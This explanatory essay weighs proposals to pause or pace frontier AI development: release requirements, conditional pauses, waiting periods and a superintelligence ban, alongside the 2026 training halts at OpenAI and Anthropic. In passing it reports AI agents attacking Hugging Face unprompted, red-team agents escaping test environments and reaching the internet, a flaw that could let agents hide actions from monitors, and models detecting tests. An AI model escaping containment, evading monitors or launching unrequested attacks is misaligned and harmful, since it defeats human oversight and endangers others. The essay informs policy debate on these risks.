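Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made an early case against a pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She argued that safety researchers learn by working with capable models, so a pause would slow their work too. Countries that ignored the pause would catch up or pull ahead. Computer hardware would also keep improving, so models' abilities might jump when training resumed.

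The objections in September 2026 were blunter. President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mark Zuckerberg told AI companies to police themselves without asking permission or forming a cartel, according to a paraphrase in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is openly hostile to a slowdown.

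Neither man was proposing strict release requirements. Trump's accord with six companies has no legal force, and a company that polices itself also decides what counts as passing. A stricter version would allow training to continue but let a regulator block any release. OpenAI said in June that decisions about pace shouldn't be left to "any one lab, company, or special interest group" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But the blueprint it published that week gave evaluators no power to block a model.

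Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI development to slow down but opposes a full pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not reach powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

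In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi points out that the first reason applies only to a pause that China doesn't join. He wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would support a pause that included everyone, and presumes the answer is no. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would notice if it couldn't. These are fair questions, because a promise to stop is of little use unless someone can tell what evidence would trigger it.

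### The conditional pause

Under a conditional pause, a developer keeps training unless a test shows that its model has crossed a danger threshold and the matching safeguards aren't ready. In that case, the developer stops until they are. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from 2023, worked this way.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, defended responsible scaling policies (RSPs) as a form of pause in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He argued that anyone who calls for a pause should say what would allow work to resume. A scaling policy sets those conditions, and governments could later turn it into law.

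Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was more ambivalent in *We're Not Ready* (2023). If it were up to him, he wrote, the world would pause at once. But he was unsure about a partial pause, which would leave out some developers or some kinds of work. He saw scaling policies as a good compromise among people who disagreed about how close the danger was. (He is married to Anthropic's president and has since joined the company.)

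Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, objected in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) that these policies didn't specify how much risk was acceptable. Without that limit, nobody can tell whether a threshold is in the right place. Other critics pointed out that a company can change a voluntary policy when it becomes inconvenient.

Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it rolled back that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones might set the pace.

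A hypothetical example shows when this reasoning works. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its rivals and needs six months to build adequate safeguards. If it stops alone, a rival catches up after three months and may release its model with weak safeguards. The public has then gained three months of protection, and the company has lost its lead. If every developer has to stop at the same threshold, the public gets the full six months and the company keeps its lead.

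So the February change seriously weakens the case for conditional pauses that depend on one company's promise, but it does much less to weaken the case for a conditional pause set by law. Anthropic still paused nine months later, delaying its next model while rivals were close behind. This suggests that competition affects how long a company will pause alone more than whether it will pause at all.

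### A pause to give standards time

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, about a week after GPT-4's release. The letter asked all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers didn't agree quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit compliance. The protocols were meant to ensure that systems following them were safe beyond a reasonable doubt. No leading developer agreed to pause training.

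Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument seems right about research on deception but less convincing about the letter's main request, since people can write rules for audits and decide how much risk is acceptable without having a deceptive model to study.

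Anthropic returned to the subject in June 2026. Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of the company wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, because they were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors (Quartz, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* lists three things such a pause would need, none of which existed: a way to confirm that rivals had stopped, agreement on how fast is too fast, and a body with the standing to call a halt.

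On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that it had 1,224 signatories and that both OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed it. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reports that the signatories wanted the US government to back international work on technical and institutional tools for controlling how fast automated AI development advances. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary. The employees probably made their statement much easier for their employers to endorse by asking only for the means to stop, rather than for an immediate stop as the 2023 signatories had.

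Amodei went further in September and argued that the slowdown should begin immediately. His reasons were that AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had acted together on attacks nobody had requested. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet. He used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators would confirm this. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wanted to use the time partly for testing and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

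In his second essay, on 30 November, he turned this into five principles for legislation. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), companies would have to assess risks when they start training a frontier model, when they start using it internally, and before release. The authorities, rather than the company, could impose a conditional pause by stopping training if a model reached a certain level of ability without meeting the matching safety standard.

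### How a waiting period would work

Amodei also wants to slow self-improvement by making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next generation. People could study the new model during the wait, which an agency could extend. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version that exempts safety and security research.

How much a wait slows development depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 180 days, and each one lets researchers work twice as fast as the last. If they can use the new model immediately, they do the equivalent of 360 days' work at the old speed before the next one arrives. If they have to wait 90 days, they work 90 days at the old speed and 90 at double speed, which is equivalent to 270.

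| Research speed with the new model | Work lost with a 14-day wait | Work lost with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times the old speed | about 1% | about 8% |
| 2 times | about 4% | 25% |
| 5 times | about 6% | 40% |

The limit therefore has little effect when AI helps only modestly with research and much more when AI does most of it. This is useful because nobody has to predict when self-improvement will become dangerous. But the table depends on the 180-day cycle. If a company finished a model every 60 days, a 60-day wait would prevent each model from helping to build its immediate successor at all.

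### A ban until safety is shown

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The signatories wanted the ban to stay in place until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support.

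The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. Its 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describes how a ban might work. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It would track AI chips and check how their owners use them. It would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing models.

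Most release requirements let a company continue unless tests reveal a danger. The ban would reverse this burden of proof by stopping everyone until scientists broadly agree that continuing is safe, so passing a test at one company wouldn't be enough.

People sometimes confuse the ban with milder proposals that use similar words. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but they also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that their statement contains no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body. OpenAI's proposal is closer to a conditional pause, though the condition has yet to be specified.

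### What companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some training after the summer's incidents. The table lists the halts with known end dates or stated conditions for ending.

| What stopped | How long | What had to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, after the July break-in | Better isolation, monitoring and alignment training |
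| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements for the training environment |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | Attempts to break out, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |
| Anthropic's main training run for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January 2027 | Better protection of the weights and better alignment |

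These pauses stopped only part of each company's work. Fortune (2026) reports that in August OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and its customer products. It used some of the smaller runs to gather evidence about whether the large one would be safe. Anthropic has continued small-scale research during its current delay. It is also holding back the general release of some new models until its filters are better at catching misuse, so it is applying a release requirement and a training pause at the same time.

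During its 11-day pause in September, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found ways to escape their test environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses before it resumed training. The test could in principle have been run without a pause, but it would have been reckless to train more capable models while such weaknesses remained open.

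Outsiders had less evidence to rely on when training restarted. In an earlier pilot review, METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they hadn't verified this. OpenAI plans to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company hasn't explained what those improvements would be.

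In all four cases, the company decided when it had done enough. OpenAI raised its requirements during the halt in the large run that resumed on 28 August, so it again wrote the conditions after it had stopped.

OpenAI has a much clearer rule for individual alarms. According to Help Net Security, when its monitors detect that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This may be the best current example of a conditional pause, because staff know the trigger in advance and have to stop if they are unsure. Nobody has written an equivalent rule for a whole training run.

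Anthropic's delay is harder to check. The Tech Trenches critic notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the new run start. One reader quoted by Freedom Bunker suspected that Anthropic had simply missed its schedule. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports Amodei's account that the delay was proactive and didn't follow a security incident. His account has some support, because Anthropic had already told investors in its October share prospectus that it was delaying training by more than a month to protect its weights. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so even the critic believes that something in the schedule changed.

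Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. How much Anthropic has lost so far is less clear. It released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, and its shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway.

### When could requirements replace a pause?

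Release requirements could replace a pause in development if harm came mainly from released models, tests reliably found the dangers, every developer had to comply when refused permission to release a model, and standards kept up with what models can do.

Release requirements assume that harm comes from released models, which holds fairly well for misuse by customers. A criminal who wants help with a weapon usually needs access to a released model, so a developer can prevent much of the harm by withholding the model or strengthening its filters. A pause would add little protection against this misuse if the release standard were strict enough. The assumption is wrong for harm that occurs during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

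It would fail more badly if AI systems came to do most AI research. In June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he saw no cause for concern, and that the growing share of code written by AI shows little more than that the technology is helpful (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). METR has since provided better evidence. After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, it estimated in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks (range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI.

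That finding weakens Giansiracusa's argument without refuting it. METR found that most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers, which is far from AI working alone, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Still, a release check doesn't restrict this process, because the research happens before the check.

Tests are also too unreliable to be the only safeguard. Models sometimes detect that they are being tested, and UK AISI's experts failed to predict how soon a model would solve their hardest hacking test. thezvi adds that a company acting in bad faith could probably game a required risk report. Regulators could respond with wider safety margins, but a wide enough margin would block every new model and so work like a pause on releases. Companies would then have less reason to spend money on training models they couldn't sell.

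No refusal to approve a release currently binds every developer, and a pause has the same problem. Release requirements have one advantage over a pause, because a government can keep a foreign company's model out of its market but has no direct way to stop that company from training in another country. This advantage doesn't apply if the foreign developer publishes the model's weights.

The last assumption is about speed. Independent experts took nine months to draft the EU's Code of Practice. If models now improve twice as fast as before, the next nine months will bring as much progress as 18 months once did, or between 12 and 27 months across METR's range. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares governments to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. General duties go out of date more slowly than specific tests. A rule requiring developers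 to show that their safeguards can withstand skilled attackers will still make sense in two years, although the list of attacks to test will be different.

### What would make a pause worthwhile?

Someone has to verify a pause, which is easiest for large pretraining runs because they occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Smaller reinforcement learning runs are harder to detect, and improvements in method may not be visible outside the company. MIRI proposes tracking chips and banning some research to address this, but that would mean supervising many people who aren't training frontier models.

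Embedded evaluators could verify narrower promises by checking, for example, Anthropic's training schedule or a log of which projects used a new model during its first 14 days. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei mentions no such log. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and someone would have to decide what qualifies, because work on making a model follow instructions can also make it more capable. According to thezvi, Anthropic and OpenAI have so far given evaluators useful access, but less than an employee would have, partly to protect trade secrets.

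Rivals would also have to join. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support for Amodei's September essay. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Those releases are consistent with pacing as Amodei defines it, because he wants progress to continue at a safer speed, but they show how little the term commits anyone to. Anthropic's Dianne Penn likewise told CNBC about her own company's products, "We called for pacing, not pausing."

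Getting China to agree is the bigger problem. According to Alberto, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect an American monopoly. In its June post, Anthropic accepted that a meaningful slowdown would need agreement among well-resourced developers in several countries. The Council on Foreign Relations calls this an extremely complex form of arms control. The United States and China have since agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, which may build some trust, but they can't use it to confirm that a training run has stopped.

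Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, but he also estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If only American companies slowed down, a two-year delay would be at least twice as long as their lead. The rest of the time would have to come from elsewhere, and Amodei wants tighter controls on chips and stronger protection against theft and unauthorised distillation, which would slow Chinese developers without their consent. These measures might work, but they also make it harder to ask Chinese developers to cooperate.

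Estimates of the American lead over China vary. Freedom Bunker cites an index on which a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is only 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, especially in advancing the frontier rather than following it. If he is right, Chinese developers would slow down somewhat when American ones did, because they would have less to copy.

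### Would the extra time produce better standards?

The record since 2023 gives some evidence on both sides. No company paused that year, yet governments set up testing institutes and the EU published a detailed code, so a pause was not necessary for writing standards. But more than three years have passed, six times as long as the signatories asked for, and no law considered here limits catastrophic risk. Time alone was not enough. A pause might have helped by giving companies a reason to finish the standards, since they couldn't have trained larger models until they did.

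The September halt is better evidence that stopping can help, but it concerned containment, where OpenAI could look for weaknesses and repair them. Governments have to choose an acceptable level of risk, which nobody can determine by testing a server's security. A pause helps with that choice only if governments use the time to make it.

Belrose's worry about losing access to capable models applies to some pauses more than others. A developer that postpones its next training run can still study its current models, which Amodei describes as "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Researchers would lose the most under a long ban, because they could not test whether their methods work on the more capable systems they are meant for. Supporters of a ban accept this loss because they think one failed test on such a system could leave no chance to try again.

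Finally, a pause needs a condition for ending. Six months is easy to measure, but the end of a fixed period doesn't show that anything is safer. Scientific consensus is a better reason to resume but much harder to measure. Someone would have to decide which scientists count and how many must agree, and a committed minority could keep the ban in place indefinitely. That result is acceptable to someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but someone who expects it to cure diseases would also count the lives lost during each extra year of delay.

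### Where the positions fit together

The table compares the four positions by what happens while nobody is sure whether the next model will be safe.

| Position | While the evidence is incomplete | What lets work continue |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements without a pause | Training continues, and releases may have to wait | The model passes a release test |
| Conditional pause | Training continues until a model crosses a threshold | The safeguards match the threshold |
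| Pause to build standards | Training slows or stops | The standards are ready |
| Ban on superintelligence | Nobody may develop it | Scientific consensus and public support |

Release requirements and a pause can largely be combined. A person can support a ban on superintelligence and still want strict release tests for the models people already use. Most calls for a pause lack a way to tell when to resume, which a safety standard can supply. A pause can also give a regulator time to write the standard and hire people who can apply it. Amodei's five principles would combine several of these ideas by requiring tests before release, allowing officials to stop training, and imposing a short wait after every major advance.

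The two sides disagree about what to do when the evidence is incomplete. Supporters of requirements without a pause would let training continue, because the drawbacks of stopping are certain and the danger is unproven, while supporters of a ban would stop it because a mistake could be permanent. More testing narrows this disagreement but won't end it, since the two sides also differ on how much doubt is acceptable.

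Commentators also disagree about who should set the pace of AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that regulation could change this. But he objects to letting the industry set the pace, and notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked for a slowdown. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes similar timing in June. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, instead considers the regulator the weak point in Amodei's plan, because nobody would control the officials who could switch AI off. He also thinks the rules would protect large companies from new competitors.

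Amodei's motives don't affect whether his argument is sound, but they are a good reason not to let Anthropic judge its own compliance. He agrees that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Le Pogam's concern is a reason to put limits on officials, as some of the bills in Congress already do.

Anthropic's own proposals haven't settled this question. Its autumn draft bill would have required the government to persuade a judge that a disaster was close. Amodei's November principles would let officials stop training if a developer failed to meet a safety standard, without having to show that. The principles are much closer to a pause, but Tech Trenches notes that they have no bill text or sponsor.

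Anthropic plans to decide in January whether its security and alignment have improved enough to begin the training run it postponed. Amodei has promised to wait longer if they haven't. The company hasn't published a standard for that decision, and no American official has clear authority to require one.
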